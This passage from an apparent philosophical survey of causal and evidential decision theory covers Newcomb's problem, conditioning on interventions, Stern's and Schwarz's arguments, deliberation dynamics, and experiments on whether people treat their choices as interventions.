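She has good reason to think that she isn't intervening, because the predictor has an excellent record with people like her. A small doubt is enough to change the result if she conditions on her act. Suppose she is 90% sure that her act is an intervention, whichever act it is. Her probability for the million is then 0.9*q* + 0.1 × 0.99 if she takes one box and 0.9*q* + 0.1 × 0.01 if she takes two. The difference is 9.8 percentage points, which is worth \$98,000. She would have to be about 99.9% sure that she was intervening for two boxes to have the higher expected payoff.

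According to Stern, a two-boxer can respond that a choice is genuine only if it is an intervention, and that the norms of rational choice apply only to genuine choices. On this view, the agent should ignore the possibility that she isn't intervening, however likely it is, and ask what to expect if she genuinely decides to take one box or both. This defence depends on a claim about choice that the formula doesn't support.

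The proposal also requires an intervention to condition on. As Schwarz points out, whether there is one depends on why the predictor sometimes errs. If it reads people's characters perfectly but their characters don't fully determine what they do, something else must also affect their acts, and that could be *I*. If it misreads characters that do fully determine what people do, nothing else affects the act, so there is no intervention to condition on.

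An agent who is certain she won't intervene could still calculate P(o | do(a)), but Stern argues that she would then have given up Jeffrey's formula. P(o | do(a)) isn't a true conditional probability, and neither is a probability "given" an intervention that the agent is certain won't occur. She would be asking what would be likely given a hypothetical act, as causal decision theorists already do, rather than what is likely given what she actually does. Glymour and Meek's reconciliation therefore works only if the agent gives a positive probability to intervening.

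### When an independent choice is still evidence

Even if the agent is certain that she is intervening, conditioning on the intervention can give the wrong result. The Causal Markov Condition is plausible for objective probabilities, or chances, but an agent has to use her own probabilities, which also reflect her uncertainty about the chances. Stern and Schwarz both show that two things can be independent according to every hypothesis she takes seriously, yet correlated in her own probabilities.

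In Schwarz's example, *I* is an intervention and *O* is an outcome that it doesn't affect. The agent finds two hypotheses equally credible. On H₁, *I* and *O* each have a chance of 0.9, and on H₂ they each have a chance of 0.1. They are independent on both. In 1,000 such cases, we should expect these numbers:

| | I and O | I only | O only | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H₁ true | 405 | 45 | 45 | 5 | 500 |
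| H₂ true | 5 | 45 | 45 | 405 | 500 |
| Total | 410 | 90 | 90 | 410 | 1,000 |

*O* occurs in 500 of the 1,000 cases, so its probability is 0.5. But of the 500 cases in which *I* occurs, *O* occurs in 410, which is 82%. The calculation has two steps. By Bayes' rule, the intervention is evidence for H₁:

$$P(H_1 \mid I) = \frac{P(I \mid H_1)P(H_1)}{P(I)} = \frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.5} = 0.9.$$

H₁ also makes *O* likely, so

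$$P(O \mid I) = 0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82.$$

If *I* does not occur, the probability of *O* falls to 0.18. The bent coin's two tosses were correlated in the same way.

Suppose *O* is a windfall of \$100, and intervening means pressing a button that costs \$10. By Jeffrey's formula, pressing is worth 0.82 × 100 − 10 = \$72 and not pressing is worth 0.18 × 100 = \$18. The agent should therefore press, and should be willing to pay up to \$64 to do so, even though she knows that the button does not affect the windfall. Schwarz concludes that conditioning on interventions in Jeffrey's formula does not produce anything recognisable as causal decision theory.

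Stern uses a case with no choice in it to argue that the agent has not made a mistake about evidence. One meteorologist puts the chance of rain in New Orleans and the chance of bad air in Shanghai at 0.8 each, and another puts both at 0.4. You know that one of them is right but have no idea which. You then see rain in New Orleans. This should raise your probability that the first meteorologist is right from 1/2 to 2/3, so your probability of bad air in Shanghai should rise from 0.6 to about 0.67, even if you don't think the rain and the air are causally connected.

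For any two hypotheses with probabilities *w* and 1 − *w*, let $i_1$ and $i_2$ be the chances they give to *I*, and $o_1$ and $o_2$ the chances they give to *O*. If *I* and *O* are independent on both, then

$$P(I \wedge O) - P(I)P(O) = w(1-w)(i_1 - i_2)(o_1 - o_2).$$

In Schwarz's example the right-hand side is 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.16. If the agent gives both hypotheses some credence, the right-hand side is zero only if the hypotheses agree about the chance of *I* or about the chance of *O*. Stern reports that Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines had already proved an equivalent condition in their work on causal graphs. In Stern's own example the differences are smaller. One hypothesis gives the two events chances of 0.4 and 0.2, the other gives them chances of 0.6 and 0.8, and learning that the second event occurs raises the probability of the first from 0.5 to 0.56.

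Stern considers several ways to save the Markov condition for an agent's own probabilities. One is to suppose that the weather in the two cities has some remote common cause, but the reasoning is just as good if we replace the air in Shanghai with whether a European team wins the next World Cup. Another is for the agent to keep both forecasts' distributions side by side instead of averaging them, since rain and bad air are independent in each. Zhang, Seidenfeld and Liu suggest something like this for similar cases. Stern agrees that an agent may decline to settle on one probability when she has no view about which hypothesis is right. But someone who thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed may surely average to get a probability of 0.75 for heads.

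### Averaging over causal hypotheses

Stern's first solution was to change the formula. Stern (2017), in *Interventionist decision theory*, proposes a variant of Lewis's theory in which causal hypotheses take the place of dependency hypotheses. Each *K* is now a causal graph together with a distribution of chances that fits it. In the notation used here,

$$EU_{\text{Stern}}(a) = \sum_K P(K) \sum_o P(o \mid do(a), K)\, U(o).$$

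The agent works out what would happen under each hypothesis if she intervened, then averages the results using her present probabilities for the hypotheses. Pressing the button is worth 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 10 − 10 = \$40, and not pressing is worth \$50, so she should not press it. The intervention is still evidence for H₁, but this no longer affects the calculation.

The formula also works if she is unsure about the causal graph. In the cat example, suppose she can have a hypnotist make her either adore cats or be indifferent to them. If the infection makes people adore cats, her risk of being infected is 20% either way. If people catch the infection from their cats, her risk is 43% if she chooses adoration and 3% if she chooses indifference. If she thinks the two graphs are equally likely, her overall risk is about 31% with adoration and about 12% with indifference. Pearl's formula can't be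 used here without an added rule for combining graphs, because P(o | do(a)) is defined only for a given graph.

Stern presents the theory partly as an answer to James Joyce, who objected that Lewis's theory does not apply to the "small world" decisions people actually face. Lewis's dependency hypotheses are maximally specific, which makes them too detailed for a person to consider. A causal hypothesis can cover just a handful of variables, as long as it includes any common causes of them. The smoker, for example, can consider only smoking, genes and cancer.

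But the formula is not Jeffrey's. An agent who uses it has gone back to a distinctively causal rule, so the formula doesn't support Glymour and Meek's claim that the two camps can share a rule. For some time Stern thought this objection refuted their claim, but he later called that conclusion "somewhat hasty".

### Constraints on the chances of choices

The correlation between *I* and *O* disappears if the hypotheses all assign *I* the same chance. Stern therefore asks whether there is any reason to think they must do so when *I* is a choice, and discusses two principles that would guarantee it.

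*Chance Transparency* says that a choice is genuine only if the agent is certain of the chance that she will choose each option. For every option *a*, there must be a number *n* such that

$$P(Ch(a) = n) = 1,$$

where *Ch* stands for chance. *Chance Indifference* says that a choice is genuine only if every option has the same chance, so that for any two options *a* and *b*,

$$Ch(a) = Ch(b).$$

If Chance Indifference is true of a choice between two options, each option must have a chance of 0.5. It could be true even if the agent doesn't know it, but an agent who takes it to be true of her own choice will also be certain of the chances.

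Either principle blocks the objection. Suppose the agent is certain that *I* has a chance of 0.5, so that it has this chance on both hypotheses, while *O* still has a chance of 0.9 on H₁ and 0.1 on H₂. Then

$$P(H_1 \mid I) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{0.5} = 0.5,$$

$$P(O \mid I) = 0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.5.$$

Intervening tells her nothing about which hypothesis is true, so it tells her nothing about the windfall. The number needn't be 0.5. If *I* had a chance of 0.3 on both hypotheses, P(H₁ | I) would be (0.3 × 0.5) / 0.3, which is again 0.5. Stern proves the general result for any number of hypotheses, where *c* is the chance that all of them give to *I* and $w_k$ is the probability of hypothesis *k*:

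$$P(I \mid O) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, c\, P_k(O)}{\sum_k w_k\, P_k(O)} = c = P(I).$$

Small differences in the chances do little harm unless the windfall is large. If *I* had a chance of 0.52 on H₁ and 0.48 on H₂, the windfall would have a probability of 0.516 if she pressed the button and 0.484 if she didn't. She would overvalue pressing the button by \$3.20, which isn't enough to make her pay \$10. But if the windfall were \$1,000,000, she would overvalue it by \$32,000.

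Stern connects Chance Transparency with the view that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing themselves. Even if this view is right, I could know that I am about to go for a run without knowing that the chance of my going was exactly 0.7. Someone trying to stop smoking may have very little idea how likely she is to light a cigarette this evening.

Chance Indifference rests on the idea that an agent's choice would not be fully her own if the chances favored one option. Stern admits that this may be naive, since upbringing, genes and personality all dispose people to choose in certain ways. He likes it because it also applies to exotic choices. Evidence about the effects of a choice can make one option more likely than another, which would violate Chance Indifference but not Chance Transparency.

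Under Chance Indifference, a choice in Newcomb's problem is an intervention with a 50% chance of going either way. If the prediction is independent of the choice, no predictor can be right about such choices more than half the time in the long run. An agent who believes that the predictor is 99% accurate must therefore think that most people in her position aren't making genuine choices, and that she probably isn't either. Two-boxing would be the right advice only for genuine choices, which hardly anyone in the problem makes.

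Stern sets out to show what someone must believe about choice to get causal recommendations from Jeffrey's formula, but does not claim that anyone should believe it. If a reader finds Chance Indifference incredible and takes this as an argument against causal decision theory, he says, "that's fine by me". Evidential and causal decision theorists could share Jeffrey's formula, but only if causal decision theorists accepted a much more contentious theory of choice than most of them have defended.

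### Whether Lewis's formula makes interventions redundant

Schwarz thinks that causal decision theorists can do without interventions. He calls Stern's 2017 formula "doubly causal" because it averages over causal hypotheses and then conditions on do(a) within each one. But the averaging is enough to recommend two-boxing if each hypothesis specifies what is in the opaque box. Conditioning on do(a) then corrects nothing, and Stern's formula becomes the Lewis–Skyrms formula, with causal models as its hypotheses. An agent who uses that formula doesn't have to find an intervention to condition on, and she can't end up conditioning on a muscle twitch.

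Schwarz soon took some of this back in *IDT again*, where he reports that Stern convinced him in conversation that it wasn't so easy. On the hypothesis that the box is full, the chance of a full box is 1, and it presumably stays 1 whatever the predictor forecast. The arrow from the forecast to the box is then redundant. Causal models normally obey a *Minimality Condition*, which forbids arrows that one could delete while still satisfying the Markov condition. Schwarz concludes that anyone who wants to use standard causal models probably has to represent Newcomb's problem with a single hypothesis, at least if she knows how accurate the predictor is. On that hypothesis, the forecast doesn't yet have a definite value and is correlated with the act.

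With only one hypothesis, its probability is 1, and the Lewis–Skyrms formula gives the same values as Jeffrey's, \$990,000 for taking one box and \$11,000 for taking two. Replacing *a* with do(a) again makes taking two boxes worth \$1,000 more than taking one. Whether interventions are redundant therefore depends on how much each hypothesis specifies. If each one specifies what is in the box, as Lewis's dependency hypotheses do, do(a) adds nothing. If they don't, the correlation between act and forecast affects the expected utilities again, and do(a) or something else is needed to remove it.

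In his 2016 dissertation, Stern concedes that his theory takes two steps to reach causal verdicts and Lewis's takes one, but he thinks the extra step is worth it, partly because his theory lets people reason with hypotheses about only a few variables. Someone considering Fisher's gene may know that it causes both smoking and cancer without having a detailed hypothesis about her own future health. If she knows only that, conditioning on smoking will raise her probability of cancer, but do(smoke) will not.

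Schwarz doubts, however, that a choice in Newcomb's problem can be treated as do(a). The agent should be confident that the predictor has foreseen whatever she decides, so her decision can hardly be an outside influence that is independent of the forecast. If it isn't independent, even Stern's theory will recommend one-boxing. Schwarz ends up more reserved about using causal models in decision theory at all. Lewis does not face this problem, because his hypotheses don't have to be causal models and can be as simple as that the box contains a million dollars.

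### A computer that is better left alone

Most arguments for causal formulas rely on strange cases in which an act and a state have a common cause. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, argues that causal information is also indispensable in ordinary ones. Suppose your computer works most of the time but sometimes freezes. There is no repair shop nearby, and you know nothing about computers. You should leave it alone, and you can work this out without any exact probabilities. Two claims are enough:

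1. Leaving the computer alone won't change how likely it is to work.
2. Trying to fix it will make it less likely to work.

Vassend shows that these claims conflict if one reads them as claims about conditional probabilities. Suppose the computer has frozen about once every three weeks, so that your probability that it will get through next week is 2/3. On this reading, the first claim is that the probability is also 2/3 given that you leave it alone. The second is that it is lower given that you try to fix it, say 1/3. But your overall probability must be an average of the two, weighted by how likely you are to do each. If there is a 10% chance that you will try to fix the computer, the average is

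$$0.9 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 0.1 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 0.63,$$

which isn't 2/3. Both claims can be true only if you are certain to leave the computer alone, and someone who is still deciding what to do will not usually be certain of that.

On Pearl's approach, the claims are compatible because leaving a system alone preserves its graph and probabilities, while an intervention changes them. Vassend illustrates this with a finely tuned mechanism that has the same structure as a thermostat. Suppose that half of all nights are cold, and that a thermostat keeps the room at the right temperature on 95% of nights if the householder leaves it alone. If she forces the heater on or off, the chance of the right temperature falls to 50%.

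An evidential decision theorist still gets the right answer about the computer, since it is more likely to work given that you leave it alone than given that you try to fix it. Vassend accepts that one can choose conditional probabilities that give this result, but he objects to how one justifies them. He argues that if evidential decision theorists may use any causal reasoning to set their conditional probabilities, they can copy causal decision theory in every case. In Fisher's example, they could stipulate that P(cancer | smoking) equals P(cancer | do(smoking)), and the two theories would then agree.

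They could also reject the first claim and say that leaving the computer alone makes it slightly more likely to work than you thought before you decided. Vassend finds this odd because your probability that the computer will work would then depend on what you expect yourself to do, and not only on how often it has frozen in the past. This may be less odd than it sounds, because the computer built up that record during weeks when you weren't trying to fix it. The record is therefore evidence of how likely it is to work if you leave it alone, and your overall probability should be lower if you might be about to open the case. Vassend's example shows that people often think about a system apart from anything they might do to it, but it is less clear that they need to do so to choose well.

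Vassend thinks that interventionists overlooked cases like the householder's because many of them treat every decision as an intervention, although deciding not to intervene is also a decision. In Newcomb's problem, both acts delete the arrow from character to act. The householder deletes the arrow from the weather to the heater by forcing the heater on or off, but not by leaving the thermostat alone.

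## Reasons to treat one's own choice as an intervention

Pearl's formula favours taking both boxes because it treats the choice as independent of the agent's character. An agent might reasonably ask why she should think of her choice that way, when her character helps to explain most of what she does.

Some of the reasons people have given support causal independence, meaning that the agent's character has no influence on her act. Others support only evidential independence, meaning that the act gives her no evidence about her character. The act can be evidentially independent of her character even if her character caused it, and evidential independence is enough to make taking two boxes the better option under Jeffrey's formula.

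### The deliberator's standpoint

The philosopher Frank Ramsey called a person's present action an ultimate contingency. Roughly, someone who is deciding what to do treats her action as open and asks what else would follow from it. Later philosophers turned this thought into an argument about probabilities:

1. An agent who is still deliberating has no probabilities for her own options.
2. If she has no probabilities for them, her acts can't be evidence for her of anything else.
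3. If her acts aren't evidence about the predictor's forecast, she should give the forecast the same probability whichever act she is considering.

Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi defended the claim that she has no such probabilities, partly by considering bets. Suppose Ann is choosing between a party and a film, and seeing the film is worth \$3 more to her. A friend offers to sell her a ticket that pays \$10 if she goes to the party. If the ticket costs less than \$7, she should buy it and go. If the ticket instead pays \$10 for seeing the film, she should buy it at any price below \$10. If these prices measured her confidence, she would be 70% confident of going to the party and 100% confident of seeing the film, but the probabilities of two exclusive options can't add up to more than 100%. The prices depend on the prize and on how much she prefers the film, not on how likely she is to do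 either.

Spohn and Levi also thought that probabilities for one's own options would be useless in choosing among them. Johnston and colleagues leave these probabilities out of their models for a related reason. When an agent starts deliberating, she doesn't know what she will choose, but by the time she finishes she has chosen, so her uncertainty about her choice isn't like her uncertainty about the weather.

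Wlodek Rabinowicz and Alan Hájek reject the claim. People often predict their own choices and can bet on them. A woman who has ordered the same dish on her last fifty visits to a restaurant can think about what to order and still be confident she will order it again. Ann's tickets are not a counterexample, because the prizes were large enough to change what she did. If Ann were choosing between two careers, a ticket that paid \$1 if she became a lawyer would hardly affect her choice, so the price she would pay for it could reflect her confidence.

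James Joyce allows a deliberating agent to have beliefs about what she will do, but he thinks she needn't base them on her past record, because her decision gives her new evidence. Once the diner decides to try the fish, her decision is better evidence of what she will order than fifty earlier visits. Yang Liu and Huw Price argue that Joyce's disagreement with philosophers like Spohn and Levi is largely about words, since both sides think an agent's relation to her own present choice differs from an observer's. But if an agent's decision to take one box is excellent evidence that she will take one box, it may also be evidence that the predictor foresaw it.

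An agent can probably also get evidence from her acts even if she has no probabilities for them. In Dawid's aspirin example, the person has probabilities for her headache under each choice but none for the choice itself. Similarly, a one-boxer could say that the million has a probability of 99% if she takes one box and 1% if she takes both, without saying how likely she is to do either. Ortega (2015), in *Subjectivity, Bayesianism, and Causality*, argues that an agent must distinguish her actions from her observations because they call for different changes in belief, but this leaves open how much an action should change her beliefs about the past.

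Ramsey's own claim didn't depend on whether agents have probabilities for their acts. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, quotes him as writing that a present choice is "(for us) irrelevant to any past event", although other people, or the same person later, can treat it as a sign of the past. A machine that Johnston and colleagues describe for another purpose shows why this is plausible. One of its two arms always pays \$100 and the other pays nothing. If a player who knows which is which pulls the left arm, an onlooker learns that the left arm pays. The player learns nothing about the machine from her own pull, because she chose the arm using what she already knew. In Newcomb's problem, however, the agent doesn't know the forecast, so she may learn something about it from her choice.

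Even if Ramsey was right, his claim supports only evidential independence. An agent's character could still cause her act, and an onlooker could rightly treat the act as a sign of it. Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, links evidential independence to causal independence. He proposes that, as part of what causation means, an agent's causal beliefs constrain the conditional probabilities she uses in deciding. On this view, if she should treat one-boxing as evidence for the million even as she decides, Newcomb's problem is a case of strange causation rather than one in which her act is evidence for the million without causing it. Price recommends taking one box in the most "supernatural" versions of the problem and two boxes in more realistic ones. He expects experts to suspect a verbal trick at first, since changing what we call a cause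 doesn't make an irrational act rational.

### Knowing one's own inclinations

Another argument grants that an act can be evidence about its causes, but holds that an agent usually knows enough about herself to make this evidence redundant. Huttegger illustrates the idea with a tickle. Suppose an agent feels a tickle in her little finger if the million is in the box, and feels nothing if it isn't. Once she has checked her finger, her choice can't tell her anything more about the box. In general, a fact *T* *screens off* a state *S* from an act *A* if

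$$P(S \mid A \wedge T) = P(S \mid T).$$

Nobody expects a tickle like that, but an agent might notice an inclination to take one box or both. Suppose that half of all agents have each inclination, that 90% of them follow it, and that the predictor detects inclinations with 99% accuracy and uses no other information. Jeffrey's formula then gives these values:

| What she knows about her inclination | Take one box | Take both boxes |
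|---|---|---|
| Nothing | \$892,000 | \$109,000 |
| She is inclined to take one | \$990,000 | \$991,000 |
| She is inclined to take both | \$10,000 | \$11,000 |

If she knows nothing about her inclination, one-boxing is good evidence that she has the inclination that leads to a million. Once she knows her inclination, her act gives her no further evidence about the forecast, and taking both boxes is worth \$1,000 more whichever forecast was made.

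Ellery Eells argued that a rational agent always has information that screens off the forecast from her act. He assumed that a common cause, such as her character, can lead her to one-box only by giving her beliefs and desires that make one-boxing seem best, and that she knows what her beliefs and desires are. If both assumptions hold, this knowledge, which he called a *metatickle*, is enough to screen off the forecast. Price defended a similar strategy in the 1980s. The argument does not change the causal graph, since her character still influences her act through her beliefs and desires. It therefore supports only evidential independence.

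Stern points out that the predictor might also predict whether a person will follow her inclination. Suppose it predicts 99% of choices correctly, whichever way people are inclined. A woman who knows she is inclined to take one box should then assign a 99% probability to the million being there if she takes one box, and 1% if she defies her inclination and takes both. Her inclination no longer screens off the forecast from her choice, so Jeffrey's formula again gives taking one box the higher expected utility.

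Lewis accepted that a fully rational agent couldn't face a Newcomb problem if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought decision theory should also apply to partly rational agents, who may not know how strong their desires are until they act. Huttegger replies that we can compare the best versions of two theories without asking whether everyone can follow them. An agent also needs some access to her beliefs and desires to calculate expected utilities. He adds, following Robert Stalnaker, that this access needn't be conscious, because if people can have unconscious beliefs, they can also have unconscious beliefs about their beliefs.

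### How deliberation might remove the evidence

In Jeffrey's version of the argument, an act may be evidence about the forecast when an agent starts deliberating, but she acts on the beliefs and desires she has when she finishes. He thought that by then her act would give her no further evidence about the forecast. Brian Skyrms objected that she might never reach a state in which this is true.

Let *p* be her probability that she will take both boxes. Let *g* be the million's probability if she takes one box minus its probability if she takes both. By Jeffrey's formula,

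$$EU(\text{one box}) - EU(\text{two boxes}) = 1{,}000{,}000\,g - 1{,}000,$$

so one box looks better whenever *g* is above 0.001.

In Skyrms's model, a deliberating agent becomes more confident that she will perform whichever act currently looks better. The gap *g* shrinks smoothly to zero as she becomes certain of either act. Suppose that *g* = 3.2*p*(1 − *p*) and that she starts undecided, so *g* is 0.8. Taking one box then looks much better, so *p* falls and the gap shrinks with it. When *p* is about 0.0003, the gap is 0.001 and the two acts look equally good. If *p* fell any further, taking two boxes would look better and *p* would rise again, so *p* stays there. She is almost sure that she will take one box but, as Skyrms puts it, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts".

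With these numbers, she ends up there unless she starts out more than about 99.97% confident that she will take both boxes. The two theories still disagree, because evidential decision theory arguably permits either act when the two acts tie, while causal decision theory permits only two-boxing.

Eells answered with a model in which the agent feels an increasing urgency to decide, which pushes her out of indecision. Huttegger objects that this urgency isn't part of her preferences among the outcomes, and that Eells had therefore in effect invented a new decision theory.

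Huttegger's own solution keeps the assumption that she leans towards the better-looking act but drops the assumption that the gap depends on how certain she is. In his model, the gap keeps shrinking as she learns about herself, even if she is undecided, and it doesn't widen again. Suppose it starts at 0.8 and halves with each round of reflection. After nine rounds it is about 0.0016, and one box still looks better by roughly \$560. After the tenth it is about 0.0008, and two boxes look better by roughly \$220. Until then she has been growing more confident that she will take one box. Now she starts to lean towards taking both and, if she keeps reflecting, becomes certain that she will.

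Huttegger shows that this happens in a wide class of models. In one of them, the agent also ends up certain that the opaque box is empty whatever she does. He thinks Skyrms's agent stops too soon, because a tie between the acts is no reason to stop thinking while they are still correlated with the forecast. A slight further drop in the correlation would also break the tie and make taking two boxes look better.

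In these models, which choice looks better depends on when the agent has to choose. If the agent in the example had to choose after five rounds, the gap would be 0.025 and taking one box would still be worth \$24,000 more than taking both. The gap may also stop shrinking before it is small enough to favor taking both, because reflection can't reveal facts she has no access to. Huttegger accepts that she may reasonably believe the predictor knows more than she does about how she makes decisions.

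Huttegger says that an agent acts with *integrity* if her choice depends only on her beliefs, her desires and a decision rule she endorses. If she thinks that a predictor can exploit hidden influences on her choice, she doesn't see herself as acting with integrity, and evidential decision theory may still recommend taking one box. A causal decision theorist in her position would take both boxes, but she too would believe that something besides her beliefs and desires influenced her choice. Huttegger thinks that she "may choose correctly for the wrong reasons".

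His argument therefore depends on what the agent thinks the predictor knows. If she thinks the predictor knows only what she could learn by reflecting, the argument gives her an evidential reason to take both boxes. But the predictor's excellent record may be a reason to suspect that it knows more.

### Choosing as assigning a treatment

One might think of choosing an act as similar to assigning a treatment in a randomised trial, where a coin toss decides who gets the drug. The agent assigns herself an act, whatever she would have done out of habit.

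The obvious objection is that an agent's choice isn't randomised. Her character presumably affects what she chooses, whereas the patients' characters don't affect the toss.

One reply is that a choice doesn't have to be random to count as an intervention if whatever influences it doesn't affect the outcome in any other way. Ann may like betting because her father did, but her father's habits don't affect how the coin lands. She can therefore treat her bet as an intervention when she works out what she might win. Most everyday choices are probably similar enough to treat the same way. The reply fails in Newcomb's problem, where two-boxers need the analogy between choice and intervention, because the agent's character affects both her act and the forecast.

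How someone carries out a decision also affects whether it is a clean intervention. Heckerman and Shachter imagine a physician who could secretly give a patient a drug or pay him to take it. Paying him might improve his health in other ways, for example if he spent the money on better food. If so, the payment would not be a clean intervention on whether he takes the drug, even if the physician had tossed a coin to decide whether to pay him.

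An agent could actually randomise by tossing a coin, taking one box on heads and both on tails. As long as she obeyed the coin, there would be causal independence between her character and how many boxes she took, not just a lack of evidence. The predictor could foresee how many she took only by foreseeing the toss. But her decisions to toss the coin and to obey it would still come from her character, and she would have given up the choice she wanted advice about, between one box and two. Schwarz's muscle twitch is a more extreme case, because the agent doesn't choose it at all.

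### Learning from people who chose before

An agent also has a practical reason to want her act to count as an intervention. She often has records of how other people fared after making the same choice, and she needs to know what those records imply about her own case.

Dawid's account of causality starts from the need to predict the outcome of each option. Someone deciding whether to take aspirin can estimate how long her headache would last under each choice from the records of two large groups, one that took aspirin and one that did not. This simple method requires her to regard herself as *exchangeable* with the first group if she takes aspirin and with the second if she doesn't. People are exchangeable for her if swapping them would not change her probabilities.

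The groups may not be comparable. Dawid gives the example of morning and evening headaches, where evening ones tend to last longer. Here are some made-up average durations:

| | With aspirin | Without aspirin |
|---|---|---|
| Morning headache | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| Evening headache | 3 hours | 4 hours |

Aspirin takes an hour off both kinds of headache. But suppose that 80% of the people who took it had evening headaches, compared with 20% of those who didn't. The first group's headaches lasted 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6 hours on average, and the second group's lasted 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.4 hours. Someone who compared only the averages would conclude that aspirin makes headaches slightly longer.

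Dawid deals with this by separating the treatment that someone selects for a patient, *T\**, from the treatment that the patient actually gets, *T*. He calls the selection *ignorable* if, once we fix the treatment the patient gets, the selection is no evidence about her response *Y*:

$$Y \perp\!\!\!\perp T^* \mid T.$$

In the headache example, the selection is not ignorable. If a doctor selected a patient for aspirin, the patient probably has an evening headache, which will last longer than a morning one with or without aspirin. Nobody can test ignorability from the records alone, because everyone in them got the treatment the doctor selected. Dawid thinks the most convincing reason to assume ignorability is that a randomising device made the selection.

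His main result is that if the selection is ignorable, people respond to a treatment in the same way whether it arose naturally or someone imposed it. The proof also assumes consistency, meaning that people who get a treatment in the ordinary way respond like people whose doctor selected that treatment and who then had it imposed on them.

To use the records, the agent must assume that the selection was ignorable and that the people in them were like her before they were treated. She must also assume that one person's treatment does not affect another's response, as it might with a vaccine.

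The records in Newcomb's problem don't satisfy these conditions. If a guard forces a player who had selected one box to take both, the million is probably still there. The player's selection is therefore evidence about what he gets, even though the guard determined what he did. So an agent can't infer from the success of earlier one-boxers that being forced to take one box would make the million more likely.

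A one-boxer can reply that nobody is going to impose her choice on her. If she takes one box, she will be one of the people who selected one box, so she expects to be exchangeable with them. A two-boxer thinks this is true but irrelevant, because although the one-boxer would resemble those people in having a full box, taking one box wouldn't have filled it. Dawid's conditions make the disagreement precise but don't resolve it. He assumes that the agent is free to set her own act, and ignorability is a condition on the people in the records, not on her.

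*A Decision-Based View of Causality* (2013) connects causal and evidential independence more closely. In its framework, if a decision doesn't affect a variable, learning the decision doesn't change the decision maker's beliefs about that variable, given whatever else she is holding fixed. The two-boxer's conclusion would then follow because taking a box has no effect on the forecast. But a one-boxer rejects the inference from no effect to no change in belief. The reverse inference, from no correlation to no effect, is also unreliable. A well-regulated heater shows no correlation with the room's temperature, yet turning it off would make the room colder.

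### When an action counts as an intervention on a variable

Johnston and colleagues ask what a decision maker must know to treat her actions as interventions. Their example is a novelist who wants to sell more books and has data on other authors' sales, genres and past success. Suppose a causal graph learned from the data implies that romance sells better than science fiction. It isn't obvious that her deciding to write a romance is the same as do(genre = romance). She may know nothing about romance and write a bad one. She could also write a science fiction novel designed so that the bookseller's algorithm misclassifies it as romance, and the graph would be a poor guide to its sales.

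The novelist can use the data directly if genre and past success affect sales by the same unknown rule for every book, past or future, whatever she does. Johnston and colleagues prove that, given some technical conditions, this assumption is equivalent to a symmetry in which, with enough data, she could swap any book in the records for one of her own without changing her predictions.

This is a strong assumption. Suppose she had written 999 books and was predicting the sales of her next one. If she had unlimited data on strangers' books, the assumption would require her to treat her own sales record as adding no information. Johnston and colleagues think the assumption is reasonable for something like a light switch, which is designed to work the same way every time, but usually not for book sales or human health.

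They therefore look for a weaker assumption, which they call *precedent*. Precedent means that anything the decision maker could do, in any circumstances in which she might do it, has happened before in the data, although she may not know which cases match hers. They also assume that hidden factors don't happen to balance each other exactly.

Consider a person who wants to know whether losing weight would help her to live longer. She has data on people who went to dieticians, sports coaches, doctors or surgeons, including their body mass index (BMI) and whether they later died. Write *Z* for whom they went to, *X* for BMI and *Y* for death. The people also differ in hidden ways, *E*, such as how they lost weight and why. Suppose she finds that among people with the same BMI, the death rate is the same whomever they went to:

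$$Y \perp\!\!\!\perp Z \mid X.$$

If the hidden differences mattered, matching death rates would be surprising. Suppose that among people who reach a certain BMI, 6% of those who dieted die within some period, compared with 10% of those who had surgery. In a group where three quarters dieted, the death rate would be 0.75 × 6% + 0.25 × 10% = 7%. In a group where only a quarter dieted, it would be 9%. The rates could match only if some other difference between the groups cancelled this one. Johnston and colleagues prove that if such coincidences have probability zero and the person's actions have precedent, BMI and death are related in her case as they are in the data. She can then predict her risk of death by treating her actions as interventions on BMI. She needs to know how they would affect her BMI, but she doesn't need to model every diet separately.

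The result requires her to know quite a lot. She has to find an exact independence, but real data can show only an approximate one. The groups must differ in their hidden circumstances, because if nearly everyone dieted, she could learn nothing about surgery from equal death rates. To rule out coincidences, she needs to know something about the causal graph, for example that whom people went to affected their BMI rather than the reverse.

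The hidden circumstances must also influence BMI. If they don't, the groups can have equal death rates even though those circumstances affect who dies and the person's actions might change them. Johnston and colleagues admit that it is hard to be sure a suitable hidden variable exists. They suggest testing the method on cases where both kinds of data are available, by checking whether its predictions match experimental results.

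The same test applies to a record of Newcomb's problem. Suppose that the predictor reads character perfectly and that 90% of people act in character. In one town, 90% of people have a one-boxing character, and in another only 10% do. Among one-boxers, the share who find the million is 0.81 / 0.82, or about 99%, in the first town and 0.09 / 0.18, or 50%, in the second. People who made the same choice fared differently depending on their town, so the independence that Johnston and colleagues require does not hold. An agent with these records couldn't use the one-boxers' success rate in either town to predict what she would get if she intervened to take one box.

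## Whether people reason as if their choices were interventions

In psychologists' experiments on ordinary choices, people mostly seem to treat their choices as interventions. But many people take only one box when given Newcomb's problem, and students in one experiment changed how long they kept an arm in cold water to match what they thought was a sign of good health.

### Choosing with an imagined intervention

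In *The causal psycho-logic of choice*, Sloman and Hagmayer (2006) proposed that people making a deliberate choice imagine intervening to perform an act and use a simplified causal model of their situation to work out what would follow.

Hagmayer and Sloman (2009), in *Decision Makers Conceive of Their Choices as Interventions*, tested this theory in four experiments. The first two examined whether people choose on the basis of causes or correlations. A made-up example shows how one can separate them. Suppose a survey finds that 80% of people with a plant in their bedroom sleep well, compared with 40% of everyone else. One group of participants reads that plants freshen the air. Another group reads that calm people tend both to keep plants and to sleep well. The two graphs are

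plant → sleep

plant ← calmness → sleep

The survey figures are the same for both groups. Someone who relied only on the figures would buy a plant in either case, while someone who imagined an intervention would buy one only if plants freshen the air. Hagmayer and Sloman found that their participants based their choices on the causal structure.

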